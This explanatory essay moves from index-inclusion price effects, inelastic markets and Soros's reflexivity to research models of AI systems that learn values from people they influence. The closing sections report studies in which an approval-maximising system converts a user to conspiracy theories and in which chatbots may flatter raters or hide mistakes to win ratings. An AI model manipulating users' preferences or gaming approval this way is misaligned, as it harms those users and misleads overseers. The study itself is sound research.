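New members have become smaller relative to the index, but this explains less than one percentage point of the decline in the index effect. Cheaper trading looks like a more promising explanation. The average gap between trade prices and the midpoint of quoted prices fell from 0.60% to 0.06%, but mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, while much of the decline in the index effect came later. Costs also fell far less for large institutional trades, which resemble an index fund's purchases more closely.

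Moves between indices matter more. When a company moves up from the S&P MidCap 400 to the S&P 500, funds tracking the 500 buy its shares and funds tracking the 400 sell them. In the example of a company with 100 million shares, if S&P 500 funds need 7 million and MidCap 400 funds must sell 5 million, other owners have to supply only 2 million, and the price rises by 0.8% instead of 2.8%.

Such moves accounted for 74 of the 106 additions (70%) that Vijh and Wang studied from 2016 to 2020, compared with about 40% in Greenwood and Sammon's sample from the mid-1990s. This change in the mix can't explain much of the decline on its own. In the late 1990s, the effect was 9.6% for companies joining from outside and 5.8% for those moving up. If those effects had stayed the same while the proportion moving up rose from 40% to 70%, the average would have fallen by only about 1.1 percentage points. The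 rest of the decline happened within the two groups. By the early 2010s, the effect was 1.6% for companies joining from outside and −2.6% for those moving up.

A price fall is odd when a company moves up from the MidCap 400 to the S&P 500, because funds tracking the S&P 500 own a larger fraction of their companies, so the move should still bring net buying. Vijh and Wang found that in 2016–2020 companies moving up fell 2.48% over the three days around the announcement, while companies moving down rose 1.37%. They explain this by counting all institutional investors, including those that don't track an index. At the end of 1999, institutions owned 63.7% of the average S&P 500 company and 60.5% of the average MidCap 400 company. By the end of 2020, they owned 78.9% and 86.0% respectively, so a company that moves up is now likely to lose some of its institutional owners.

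Traders have also become better prepared. Greenwood and Sammon cite a Bloomberg report that a 20-person team at Goldman Sachs made $700 million a year by betting on index changes. If traders buy a share before the announcement, part of the index effect occurs before the event study begins. The average abnormal return from 100 trading days before the announcement to the day before it rose from 6.4% in the 1990s to 9.1% in the 2000s and 11.6% in the 2010s. The total through eleven trading days after the announcement was between 13% and 14% in all three decades.

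So the effect may have moved earlier instead of disappearing. If so, the price on the day before the announcement is a poor guide to the unpublished level. But S&P may also have become more likely to choose companies whose shares had just done well, which would produce the same pattern. Outsiders still can't predict its choices precisely. Over the last ten years studied, the companies it picked ranked on average about 50th by market value among the large companies outside the index.

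A trader can also prepare by holding shares ready to sell when the funds must buy. Trading has become more concentrated on the day of the change, which accounted for 15% of the volume in the surrounding two months in the 1990s and almost 30% in the 2010s. Index funds now buy 7% to 8% of a new member's shares, but the total held by institutions barely changes, so most of the sellers must be other institutions. Greenwood and Sammon think that the mispricing grew until it was worth exploiting, and that the traders who exploited it then removed most of it. The timing fits this explanation, though they admit that decisive evidence is hard to find.

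Aghaee suggests a broader cause. Prices have become less sensitive to index funds' trades in companies that were already members, too, partly because traders can hedge their bets more safely with similar shares. The sensitivity rose again during financial crises and the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people were willing to trade. This doesn't rule out Greenwood and Sammon's account, since traders can specialise in index changes and benefit from safer hedging at the same time. It does suggest that the effect could return if the traders who absorb these purchases ran short of money. (Whether anticipation could also offset an AI system's influence is a harder question.)

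### Very large companies and the rules for letting them in

The average effect can be near zero even when a few companies see large effects. On 16 November 2020, S&P announced that the electric car maker Tesla would join the S&P 500 on 21 December. Tesla was worth $387 billion, more than 1% of the whole index, and it had not been in the MidCap index, so no MidCap funds had shares to sell. Vijh and Wang estimate that Tesla's shares beat the market by 19.6% over the three days around the announcement and by 66.7% between the announcement and the change. Other good news may have contributed to the gain over those five weeks. Greenwood and Sammon's average addition effect for 2020 was −0.03% when Tesla was excluded.

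The issue came up again in 2026, when the rocket and AI company SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, on 7 July (ABC News, *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx*, 2026). Nasdaq had confirmed the entry on 26 June, and Birmingham Star's *SpaceX added to Nasdaq 100, set for passive fund boost* said it was likely to bring in billions of dollars from index funds.

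The effect of SpaceX's entry into the index would be hard to detect with an event study. Nasdaq chooses members by published rules rather than by committee, so traders can often work out which companies will join. If they expected SpaceX to join before it was listed, its public price reflected that expectation from the start.

The rules also matter because a newly listed company often has few shares that the public can trade. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, but only 5% of its shares, worth $50 billion, are tradable, and index funds own 7% of the shares that the index counts for each company. The funds need $3.5 billion of shares if the index counts only tradable ones, but $70 billion if it counts all of them, which is more than the $50 billion available.

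The supply then grows as early owners become free to sell. *Index Funds Are Being Forced to Buy SpaceX* (Ehsan, 2026) describes how a quarterly reweighting in September made index funds buy more SpaceX shares, while restrictions on existing owners expired on a schedule, allowing them to sell more. The combined effect could raise or lower the price, and its direction could not be predicted from the funds' purchases alone.

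### Money entering the whole market

An investor who thinks one share has become too expensive can buy a similar one, but the stock market as a whole has no close substitute. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen base their *inelastic markets hypothesis* on this difference. In a 2021 working paper, they estimated that moving $1 into the stock market raises its total value by about $5, a price multiplier of about 5. Aghaee's estimate implies a multiplier of only about 0.4 for a single company.

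A simplified version of their argument shows how $1 could add $5. Suppose funds own every share, and their rules require them to keep 80% of their money in shares and 20% in cash. They have $800 billion in shares and $200 billion in cash.

1. Households give the funds another $10 billion in cash. To keep to their rules, the funds try to put $8 billion of it into shares.
2. The only possible sellers are other funds. When one fund buys from another, the cash changes hands but stays within the group, which still has $210 billion of it.
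3. Share prices rise until the $210 billion makes up 20% of the total. The shares must then be worth $840 billion.

The funds tried to buy $8 billion of shares, and the value of all shares rose by $40 billion, a multiplier of 5. If the rule were 50% instead of 80%, the multiplier would be 2. Investors who are free to sell when prices rise would reduce it further.

The example also shows how money can flow "into" the stock market, despite the old objection that every buyer has a seller. The seller ends up with more cash than the rules allow and tries to buy shares. But the multiplier does not apply when someone moves savings from an ordinary share fund to an index fund, because total demand for shares stays the same. The growth of index funds therefore raises the whole market only if it draws in money from outside.

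New money could also change which shares are expensive. *Tracking Biased Weights*, by Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng, argues that it goes mainly to companies that other investors have already bid up for reasons unrelated to their prospects, because those companies have the largest weights. From 2000 to 2019, buying the smaller members of the S&P 500 and betting against the larger ones earned 10% a year, and size made no such difference outside the index. We would expect this if the index's largest members had been overpriced, but the gap in returns could have other causes.

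The size of the multiplier is open to dispute because news moves prices and money at the same time. Gabaix and Koijen try to avoid this problem by using changes in demand that are specific to individual large investors. If several of these investors were reacting to the same news, the price rise attributed to their money would really have been caused by the news. A multiplier of 5 also leaves an opportunity for anyone able to take the other side. Companies can issue new shares when prices are high, and investors with looser rules can sell. The decline of the index effect shows how much such responses can reduce the price change for a single share. But a trader who sells one overpriced share can limit the risk by buying a similar one, and there is nothing comparable to buy when betting against the whole market.

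## Feedback in whole markets

When index funds buy a company's shares, the price may rise, but the company still sells the same products to the same customers. The investor George Soros argues that market prices can also change the things they are supposed to reflect. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and earns $100 million a year, or $1 a share, and investors have bid the share price up from $10 to $40. The company sells 10 million new shares for $400 million and earns 10% a year on the money. It now earns $140 million on 110 million shares, or $1.27 each. If it had sold the new shares at $10, its earnings would have stayed at $1 a share. The higher earnings justify part of the rise in the share price and give investors a reason to pay even more.

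### Thinking that changes its own subject

Soros presented this theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) and restated it in a 2013 essay for the *Journal of Economic Methodology*. It starts from two propositions, fallibility and reflexivity. Fallibility means that participants in a situation never see it quite as it is. They can know particular facts, but their overall view is biased, inconsistent or both. Reflexivity means that these imperfect views influence the situation, because people act on them.

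In Soros's terms, thinking has a *cognitive function*, understanding the world, and a *manipulative function*, changing it to one's advantage. The world influences the mind in the first, and the mind influences the world in the second. When both operate at once, neither has a fixed starting point. Someone who says "It is raining" can check by looking outside, because the weather doesn't depend on what she says. If she says "I love you", the reply may change her feelings, and so change whether what she said is true.

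Davis (2013), in *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World*, points out that people also learn about their own motives by acting, and that the motives may then change. This half of the loop is less familiar, and most economic models rule it out by treating preferences as fixed. It is probably the more important half for a system that tries to learn people's values.

Soros calls feedback negative when it brings people's views and the actual situation closer together, and positive when it drives them apart. This has little to do with the sign of the response slope. With a slope of 0.5, a higher published figure raises support, but repeated polls still settle on a figure that comes true, so Soros would call the feedback negative. He regards the equilibrium of economics textbooks as an extreme case of negative feedback. Positive feedback can't last, because views eventually become so unrealistic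 that people notice the gap. The trend then reverses and reinforces itself in the other direction.

### Loans that raise the value of their own collateral

Soros's simplest example is a property boom. Banks lend against houses and treat the value of a house as independent of how much they lend. But easier credit raises house prices, and higher prices make the loans look safer.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Buyers each have $40,000 of their own, and a bank will lend them 80% of what similar houses last sold for. Buyers spend everything they can get, so

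new price = $40,000 + 0.8 × last price

A price of $200,000 reproduces itself, because 80% of it is $160,000. Now the bank raises its limit to 85%.

1. The next buyer can borrow $170,000 and pays $210,000.
2. The bank's valuer sees a sale at $210,000 and approves a loan of $178,500 on the next house, which sells for $218,500.
3. The house after that sells for $225,725, and the price keeps climbing toward $266,667, where it again reproduces itself.

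Prices rise by a third although neither the houses nor the buyers' savings have changed. The valuer is right about what houses sell for, but the bank is wrong to treat the price as evidence about its loans, because its own lending produced the price.

So far, prices eventually settle. Soros's boom also needs a second loop, in which rising prices lead the bank to lend more freely. While prices rise, a borrower who loses her job can sell the house for more than she owes, so few borrowers default. The bank concludes from the low default rate that it can safely raise the limit again. At a limit of 100%, there is no price at which the market settles, and each sale is $40,000 higher than the last.

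If the bank instead returns to 80% when the price has reached $266,667, the process reverses. The last buyer owes $226,667. The next four houses sell for about $253,000, $243,000, $234,000 and $227,000, and the fifth sells for less than she owes. If she then defaults, the bank has to sell her house while prices are falling. Soros argues that such forced sales make busts faster than booms.

He gives a similar account of the banking crisis of 1982. In the 1970s, banks judged countries like Brazil partly by their debt compared with national income. The lending itself improved these ratios, which encouraged more lending, until American interest rates rose.

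### What the critics said

The journal invited 18 scholars to respond for its 2013 symposium, according to *Soros and academics debate reflexivity and economics* (Oxford Martin School, 2014). Some thought the theory largely restated known ideas. Richard Bronk, in *Reflexivity unpacked* (2014), split it into parts that others had already studied, such as self-reinforcing feedback and uncertainty. He also argued that it neglects the shared stories that lead many investors to make the same mistake at once. Hands (2013), in *Introduction to symposium on 'reflexivity and economics'*, quotes a 1972 passage by the economist Morgenstern on feedback between economic theories and the economy. Morgenstern had doubted in 1928 that public forecasts could be right.

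Soros agrees that he is stating the obvious, "but only up to a point". He credits several predecessors, including Merton and John Maynard Keynes, and says the idea deserves attention because economists worked so hard to exclude it. They assumed that people's expectations are right on average and that prices stray from equilibrium only at random.

This does not answer the objection in *Reflexivity and equilibria* (Guala, 2013) that standard theory can already describe such feedback, using models that have several equilibria or in which people copy one another. The problem, Guala argues, is that people often lack the information to identify the equilibria and tipping points. The property example supports him, since it needs only one ordinary equation. But the equation doesn't show when the bank will change its limit, and Soros doesn't claim to know that either. *On the role of reflexivity in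 economic analysis* (Shaikh, 2013) credits Soros with a more definite contribution. Keynes and earlier economists had described prices moving turbulently around an underlying value, and Soros added that the underlying value moves in response to prices.

The other main criticism is that the theory is hard to test. Soros concedes that it fails the standard of his teacher, the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must make predictions that could prove it wrong. Soros says the theory that markets are efficient fails this standard too, and he argues that social science needs different standards from physics.

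Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, thinks Soros gives up on prediction too easily. Darwin could not forecast which species would evolve, but he did predict that very old rocks would contain fossils, which people later found. Beinhocker argues that Soros, similarly, can't forecast the next bubble but does predict that bubbles pass through particular phases. This would be a better defence if every bubble had to go through all the phases. Soros says that negative feedback can stop a boom at any time, so a boom that fades away early doesn't count against his theory.

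Soros also cites his success as an investor. He compares his expectations with market prices, bets on the difference and reconsiders when he loses. But Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on Soros*, point out that a failed prediction doesn't show which of its assumptions was wrong. An investor who loses money on a supposed bubble may have been wrong about the bubble or only about its timing. One man's profits are also weak evidence for a theory, since they might come from luck or from skills the theory doesn't describe.

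Soros first argued that reflexivity separates social from natural science, because only social systems have thinking participants. Rosenberg (2013), in *Reflexivity, uncertainty and the unity of science*, replied that predators and prey shape each other's evolution in much the same way without intending to. Beinhocker's definition requires only agents that pursue goals, act on their surroundings and revise their internal models, so it includes bacteria and stock-trading programs. In a postscript, Soros accepted that there is a spectrum between social and natural science rather than a sharp division.

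### Forecasts that nearly come true

Laboratory markets avoid some of the difficulty of testing, because the researcher sets the strength of the feedback. Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria*, describes experiments in which six people repeatedly forecast a price that depended on their own average forecast, through a formula they did not know. There were two versions:

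price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + a small random shock

price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + a small random shock

In both, 60 is the only forecast that comes true exactly. In the second version, prices settled near 60 within about ten rounds. In the first, the forecasters agreed with one another within two or three rounds, but on a wrong price, and prices kept swinging around 60. (Hommes calls the first version positive feedback because higher forecasts raise the price, which is not quite Soros's meaning.)

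The size of the errors explains the difference. If everyone forecasts 70 in the first version, the price is about 69.5, so they are almost right and have little reason to reconsider. In the second version the price is about 50.5, so the error is obvious. Suppose everyone makes their next forecast by giving 65% weight to the last price and 35% to their own last forecast, one of the rules that Hommes uses to model these people. Their forecasts then get about 73% closer to 60 each round in the second version, but only 3% closer in the first. Many people in the first version also followed trends, which kept the prices swinging.

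In a related experiment with an imaginary share worth 60, the price rose above 900 before it crashed. These results show that intelligent people can sustain a wrong price together. They don't test Soros's more distinctive claim that forecasts can change the underlying value, because the researchers fixed that value.

Hommes and a colleague also fitted a model to the American stock market from 1950 to 2012. In it, some investors expect the gap between price and underlying value to shrink by about 5% a quarter, while trend followers expect it to grow by 3.5%, and people switch to whichever approach has recently earned higher returns. For several quarters of the dot-com bubble, trend followers dominated the model market so heavily that the gap fed its own growth. But this result depends on calculating the underlying value from dividends and assuming that everyone expects them to grow at a constant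 rate. If investors in 1999 had good reason to expect faster growth, some of the apparent bubble in the model would be justified optimism.

### An option formula that changed its market

In one historical case, option pricing, the belief was a published formula. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price up to a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, and separately Robert C. Merton (the sociologist's son), published a theory of what an option should cost.

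In a simplified example, a share costs $100 today and will cost either $110 or $90 in a month. An option to buy it for $100 will then be worth $10 or nothing. A trader can produce the same result by borrowing $45, adding $5 of her own and buying half a share. In a month the half share is worth $55 or $45, and after repaying the loan she has $10 or nothing. If we ignore interest, the option should therefore cost $5, however likely the share is to rise. If it sells for $6, she can sell the option, use $5 of the proceeds to set up the substitute and keep the other $1 without risk. The Black–Scholes formula comes from repeating this reasoning over ever shorter periods. It assumes that prices don't jump and that their volatility, the typical size of their fluctuations, stays constant.

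Traders who used the formula sold options that looked too expensive and bought ones that looked too cheap, which pushed prices toward those the formula gave. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) studies the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which also opened in 1973. MacKenzie and Millo argue that the theory succeeded because traders used it this way and because markets changed so that its assumptions became more accurate, not because it described a pattern that already existed in prices. By the mid-1980s, tests by the economist Mark Rubinstein showed that prices followed the formula's pattern. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes option theory as having "made itself more true", though not completely or permanently.

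On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. Futures on the index, which are contracts to trade it at a later date, fell by 29% (MacKenzie, 2006, *An Engine, Not a Camera*). With a yearly volatility of 20%, a typical daily move is about 1.3%, so a one-day fall of 20% is practically impossible under the formula's assumptions.

The theory had probably made the fall worse. Large investors were using its hedging method to protect against losses, a strategy called portfolio insurance that required them to sell more futures as prices fell. This was harmless when few investors did it, but when many did, their sales lowered prices and so required further sales. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the crash as their main example of how hedging with a model can undermine the model's assumptions.

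Option prices did not return to their old pattern after the crash. Running the formula backwards gives the volatility that would justify an option's price. If the formula is right, all options on the same index with the same end date should give the same volatility. After the crash, options that protect against a steep fall gave a higher volatility than the rest, which meant buyers were paying extra for that protection. Traders call this pattern the volatility skew.

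This history supports MacKenzie's claim that traders using a theory can bring prices closer to it, but is much weaker evidence of how far the formula moved prices. The formula and the exchange appeared in the same year, and an organised exchange would have made trading easier and prices more consistent even without the formula. Mixon (2009) found that the boom in option trading did not bring a matching change in every aspect of pricing. Traders were already valuing and hedging options before 1973, and Mixon concludes that the exchange directly caused the boom while the formula played a supporting role. The history also shows that a close fit between prices and a model is poor evidence that the model is right when the people setting the prices are using it. The fit before 1987 may have reflected a shared underestimate of the risk of a crash.

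### Counting trades that trigger trades

Some physicists have tried to measure feedback without having to know what a share is worth. They use *Hawkes processes*, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use the same idea for earthquakes and aftershocks. In a market, the events are trades or price changes, and the model gives the rate at which they occur:

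rate at time t = μ + the sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all earlier events

Here μ is the rate of events that come from outside the process, such as reactions to news, and tᵢ is the time of an earlier event. The function φ describes how much that event raises the rate and how its influence fades. The area under φ is the *branching ratio*, n, which is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly.

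Suppose one piece of news causes one trade. That trade triggers n others on average, each of those triggers n more, which makes n², and so on. The total number of events for each outside event is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

as long as n is below 1. To see why, call the total S. Multiplying every term by n gives the same series without its first term, so nS = S − 1, and S = 1/(1 − n).

With n = 0.7, the total is 1/0.3, or about 3.33 events. One came from outside and led to the other 2.33, so 70% of all events are responses to earlier ones. The total rises to 10 at n = 0.9 and to 100 at n = 0.99. As n approaches 1, the market approaches a *critical* state, in which a single outside event can set off an endless chain.

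*Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) applied this to price changes in S&P 500 futures. It estimated that outside events accounted for about 70% of the changes in 1998 but less than 30% after 2007. By these estimates, the branching ratio rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7 while computers were taking over much of the trading.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, studied the same contract and found that the ratio stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. In their account, the market had always been nearly critical, and only the speed of its reactions had increased. Much of the disagreement concerns how long an event can influence later trading. Filimonov and Sornette fitted their model to short stretches of trading, so a reaction that came much later would count as an outside event. Hardiman and colleagues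 allowed an event's influence to fade slowly, over days.

Looking for slow reactions creates the opposite risk, because busy and quiet periods can look like triggering. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014) proposed a shortcut that shows why. They count the events in many equal periods and estimate

n ≈ 1 − √(mean count / variance of the counts)

If events are independent and arrive at a steady rate, the variance equals the mean and the estimate is zero. Triggering bunches events together, which raises the variance, but a changing rate raises it too. Suppose no event triggers another, and half of all hours are quiet, with 100 events on average, and half are busy, with 300. The mean is 200 and the variance is 10,200, of which 10,000 comes from the difference between quiet and busy hours. The formula then gives n ≈ 0.86, although the true value is zero.

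Filimonov and Sornette made this objection in a 2015 paper on "apparent criticality". They showed that a Hawkes model fitted to such data could give a ratio near 1 even when no event had triggered another. They also blamed inaccurate time stamps in the exchange's records. In 2019 Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette let the outside rate vary over time and rejected the claim that the markets they studied were critical.

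Their objection to values near 1 is convincing, but their remedy can make n too low, because a model whose outside rate varies freely enough will count slow chains of real reactions as outside activity. Researchers can't always tell from trading times alone whether news or earlier trades caused a busy afternoon. It seems fairly safe to say that trades trigger other trades, but whether the ratio is nearer 0.7 or 1 depends heavily on what the researcher assumes about the outside rate.

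The branching ratio measures how many trades or price changes are triggered by earlier ones, not whether they move the price toward or away from the underlying value. Even an exact ratio therefore would not measure how wrong a price is. Suppose news raises the value of a share from $50 to $53. In one market, the price jumps to $53 in a single step, and no event triggers another. In a second market, the price rises in thirty steps of ten cents. The news causes the first step, and each step triggers the next. About 97% of the price changes in the second market are responses to earlier ones, yet both markets arrive at the right price. Conversely, a share could stay at twice its underlying value for a year in which hardly any trade triggered another.

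## Models of AI systems that learn values from people they influence

In Hommes's laboratory markets, the right forecast was 60 whatever anyone believed, so he could measure a group's error. There is no such fixed answer when a system influences the people whose values it is learning. Some models of this problem test whether changing people would help the system reach a goal, such as winning approval. Others give the system no such goal and track how it and its users learn from each other.

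### Approval from a person who can change

Researchers usually describe a decision-making AI system with a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. Its best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward. The standard version assumes that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward.

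*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a person's preferences are fixed. In addition to the state of the world, it models a second state, θ, which includes everything in a person's mind that affects how she judges the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The system's actions can change both states. The same action can earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to judge it.

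In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The table gives the score Bob would assign to each action in each state.

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's approval at each step, as he judges things at that step. If it does nothing for H steps, it scores 10H. If it shows him conspiracies throughout, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, by 20 to 0. From three steps on, Bob's later approval outweighs his initial horror, so showing conspiracies scores higher, by 100 to 30 over three steps and 800 to 100 over ten.

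Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for changes a person cannot reverse. If her average approval after the change exceeds the best average the system could get without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon always changes her. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period have nearly this objective, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment.

If original Bob gave conspiracies a score far below −100 because he knew what they would do to him, converted Bob could raise his own scores to protect his new life, original Bob could respond, and the exaggeration would never end. A defender of the objective could accept the scores and conclude that converting Bob is right only if 100 points from converted Bob are worth as much as 100 from original Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute.

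Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences solves the problem if he starts in his original state, because the best policy is then to do nothing, however long the horizon. But if something else has already converted him when the developer first measures his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracies for ever. If Bob lost interest by chance and returned to his original state, the system would convert him again, against his current wishes. Measuring his preferences again doesn't necessarily help, because converted Bob would ask for more conspiracies.

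Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then score every step at −10.

### Eight objectives compared

To tell whether a system influenced Bob, we need to know how he would have developed without it. As the comparison, Carroll and colleagues use an imaginary system that never does anything, which plays the same role as the unpublished level of a poll. They define an objective as containing an influence incentive if every best policy makes the person's judgements develop differently than they would have under this inactive system.

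They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement scores the system's actions.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Influence it permits | Useful change it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Any that raises later approval enough | Change that leaves her harder to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Almost any, since earlier objections count for nothing | Change that makes her look back more critically |
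| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeping her as she was, or changing her to serve her first goals | Any later change of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | What hers would have been at each moment without the system | Any that those unassisted selves would favour | Growth beyond what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | None | All change that the system would cause, good or bad |
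| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the present step only | Any that pays at once | Help that takes time or is unwelcome at first |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the developer selects | Any that serves the selected state | Whatever the selected state opposes |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Only what all of them accept | Change that even one of them opposes |

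"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that in every state of mind the person could reach, they would rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. "Pareto" adds that no other UD policy would be rated higher in one of those states without being rated lower in another.

If Bob starts in his original state and the horizon is three steps or more, the system converts him under both real-time and final reward. Under final reward it does so even over a single step, because the newly converted Bob gives 100 to the action that converted him. The system leaves Derek alone under real-time reward but pushes him into poetry under initial, natural shifts, myopic and final reward. Under privileged reward, the result depends on which state of mind the developer selects. Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD leave both men alone whatever the developer favours, because under them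 the system does nothing.

Carroll and colleagues count Derek's life as a poet as a bad outcome, but he might reply that he had always expected to be unhappy and wanted to write anyway. Whichever view is right, the comparison shows that an objective can work well for one person and badly for another, and that the two safest objectives achieve little in these examples.

Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters a rater or hides a mistake may therefore influence its own rating. The training can also resemble myopic reward if the developer scores each answer separately. These comparisons are loose, since real training satisfies few of the model's assumptions.

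### Why a short horizon is only a partial remedy

A system that maximises Bob's approval over only one or two steps would leave him alone. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people. A system that looks only two steps ahead cannot learn a strategy that needs five, and its objective does not reward taking a loss now for a gain beyond those two steps.

But a short horizon doesn't help Bob if he is already converted, because conspiracies then earn 100 immediately. A short horizon can also create incentives that a longer one would remove. In another of the paper's examples, a user clicks on a sensational headline, finds little behind it and trusts later recommendations less. A system that looks one step ahead shows the headline to any user who still trusts its recommendations. With a longer horizon, the lost trust counts against showing the headline. YouTube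 explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A developer therefore can't choose a safe horizon without knowing when each kind of influence increases the system's reward. A short horizon also makes the system less useful. A tutor who cared only about a student's approval in the next minute would never set a difficult exercise.

### The same scores with a different story

Carroll and colleagues describe a second person, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She dislikes the nudges while tired, but exercise gives her energy, and then she is glad of them. Her scores match original Bob's when she is tired and converted Bob's when she is energised.

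Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not convert Bob. No general rule that uses only the states, actions and scores can do both, because these are identical in the two cases. A system that maximizes real-time reward converts Bob and gets Diana off the couch, while one that follows ParetoUD does neither.

This argument depends partly on what the model leaves out. A fuller description could include the facts that conspiracy theories are mostly false and that Diana may have installed the trainer because she wanted it to overrule her when she was tired. The formal model also cannot directly record what people think about how their preferences may change, so Bob cannot say that he accepts being persuaded by evidence but not by lies. Carroll and colleagues grant that the description is incomplete, but they doubt that a developer could ever gather everything relevant. The identical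 scores show only that approval scores, which are what developers mostly collect, can't distinguish Bob from Diana.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and reject waiting for neutral preferences to measure. They cite decades of research in which people form preferences while choosing, using tools and answering questions. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the matching death rate. If asking the question already shapes the answer, a system that learns people's values can't avoid influencing them to some degree. Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how people's preferences change over time, and to check that the changes are coherent, grounded in evidence, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection.

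These standards would help with Diana, who might well endorse the nudges after thinking them over, but less with Bob, who might sincerely endorse his conversion. To overrule him, someone has to decide that his reflection doesn't count, perhaps because it rests on false beliefs. That decision may be right, but it also means choosing which version of Bob has authority.

### When evidence comes back as new evidence

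Beliefs can also become entrenched when nobody has an incentive to influence anyone. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system and N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each of them makes a new measurement with random error. The users also consult the AI system, which learns from them.

Everyone's estimate is an average of the available sources, in which more certain sources count for more. Here certainty means precision, the reciprocal of the variance, so ten equally good independent measurements have ten times the precision of one. The users give the AI system's stated precision a trust weight λ₂, and the AI system gives each user's a weight λ₁. A weight of 1 would mean taking the source's word for its own precision, while 0.1 means dividing it by ten. The rules are then

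user's precision = own measurements + λ₂ × (AI system's last precision)

AI system's precision = own measurements + λ₁ × (sum of the users' last precisions)

These rules would be sensible for independent sources, but the AI system learned its belief partly from the users. The users treat the system as a separate source, and the system then learns from them again.

To see what happens to old evidence, suppose each user starts with precision c.

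1. The AI system adds up what it takes from N − 1 users and gets (N − 1)λ₁c.
2. Each user takes a fraction λ₂ of that and gets (N − 1)λ₁λ₂c.

One trip through the AI system therefore multiplies the old precision by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the echoes of each measurement fade, and new measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. New measurements then count for less and less, and the beliefs settle on a value that is almost certainly not exactly right. (The theorem as printed refers to users' private averages, which always approach the truth, but its proof concerns the combined beliefs.)

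With N = 101 there are 100 users, so the factor exceeds 1 when both weights are even slightly above 0.1. Suppose both are 0.11 and each measurement is worth one unit of precision. The AI system gets 100 × 0.11 = 11 units from the first round of measurements, and each user gets 0.11 × 11 = 1.21 units back. This is mostly new information to the user, since it comes from 99 other people. But the same measurements return on the second trip as 1.46 units, and after 50 trips each user counts them as almost 13,800 units, although all 100 measurements together were worth only 100. If the weights were 0.09, the factor would be 0.81, and the repeated contributions would shrink toward zero.

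Even with trust this low, the final belief is not exactly right, but the error need not be large. At weights of 0.11, the final belief rests on the equivalent of about 20 rounds of measurements by 100 people, so the permanent error is typically only 2% to 3% of the error in a single measurement. With higher trust, the belief settles sooner and on less evidence, but it still averages over many people. The danger is greater if early measurements share a mistake, for instance because every user has read the same false report. The loop would then preserve the mistake long after better evidence became available. For values, there may be no true number, and the loop would entrench whatever people happened to think at the start.

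### Trust in a larger crowd

If trust stays fixed as the population grows, lock-in looks unavoidable. With a million users and weights of 0.11, each trip multiplies old precision by 12,100, and the threshold for lock-in falls to weights of 0.001. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust probably doesn't stay fixed, and suggest that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than talking with five friends.

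Fixed trust is more plausible for the AI system than for its users. A standard statistical method gives each new rating the same weight as the last, so a developer with ten times as many raters becomes more certain of the result. But few people would trust a chatbot ten times as much because it had ten times as many users. The developer could also treat the users' average as a single opinion, which amounts to a weight of 1/(N − 1) for each user. The factor is then λ₂, which is below 1 whenever users trust the chatbot less than it trusts itself, regardless of the number of users. So the theorem identifies a real danger but doesn't show that large systems are past the threshold.

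Qiu and colleagues extend the proof to trust that changes slowly, as long as the factor stays above some fixed number greater than 1. This is a strong condition, because users might lose trust in a system that kept contradicting what they saw. Suppose the users in the example lowered both weights to 0.09 after 50 trips. The inflated 13,800 units would then shrink by 19% on each trip and fall below one unit after another 46 trips. In this model, lock-in lasts only as long as the trust does, but undoing it takes about as long as building it up.

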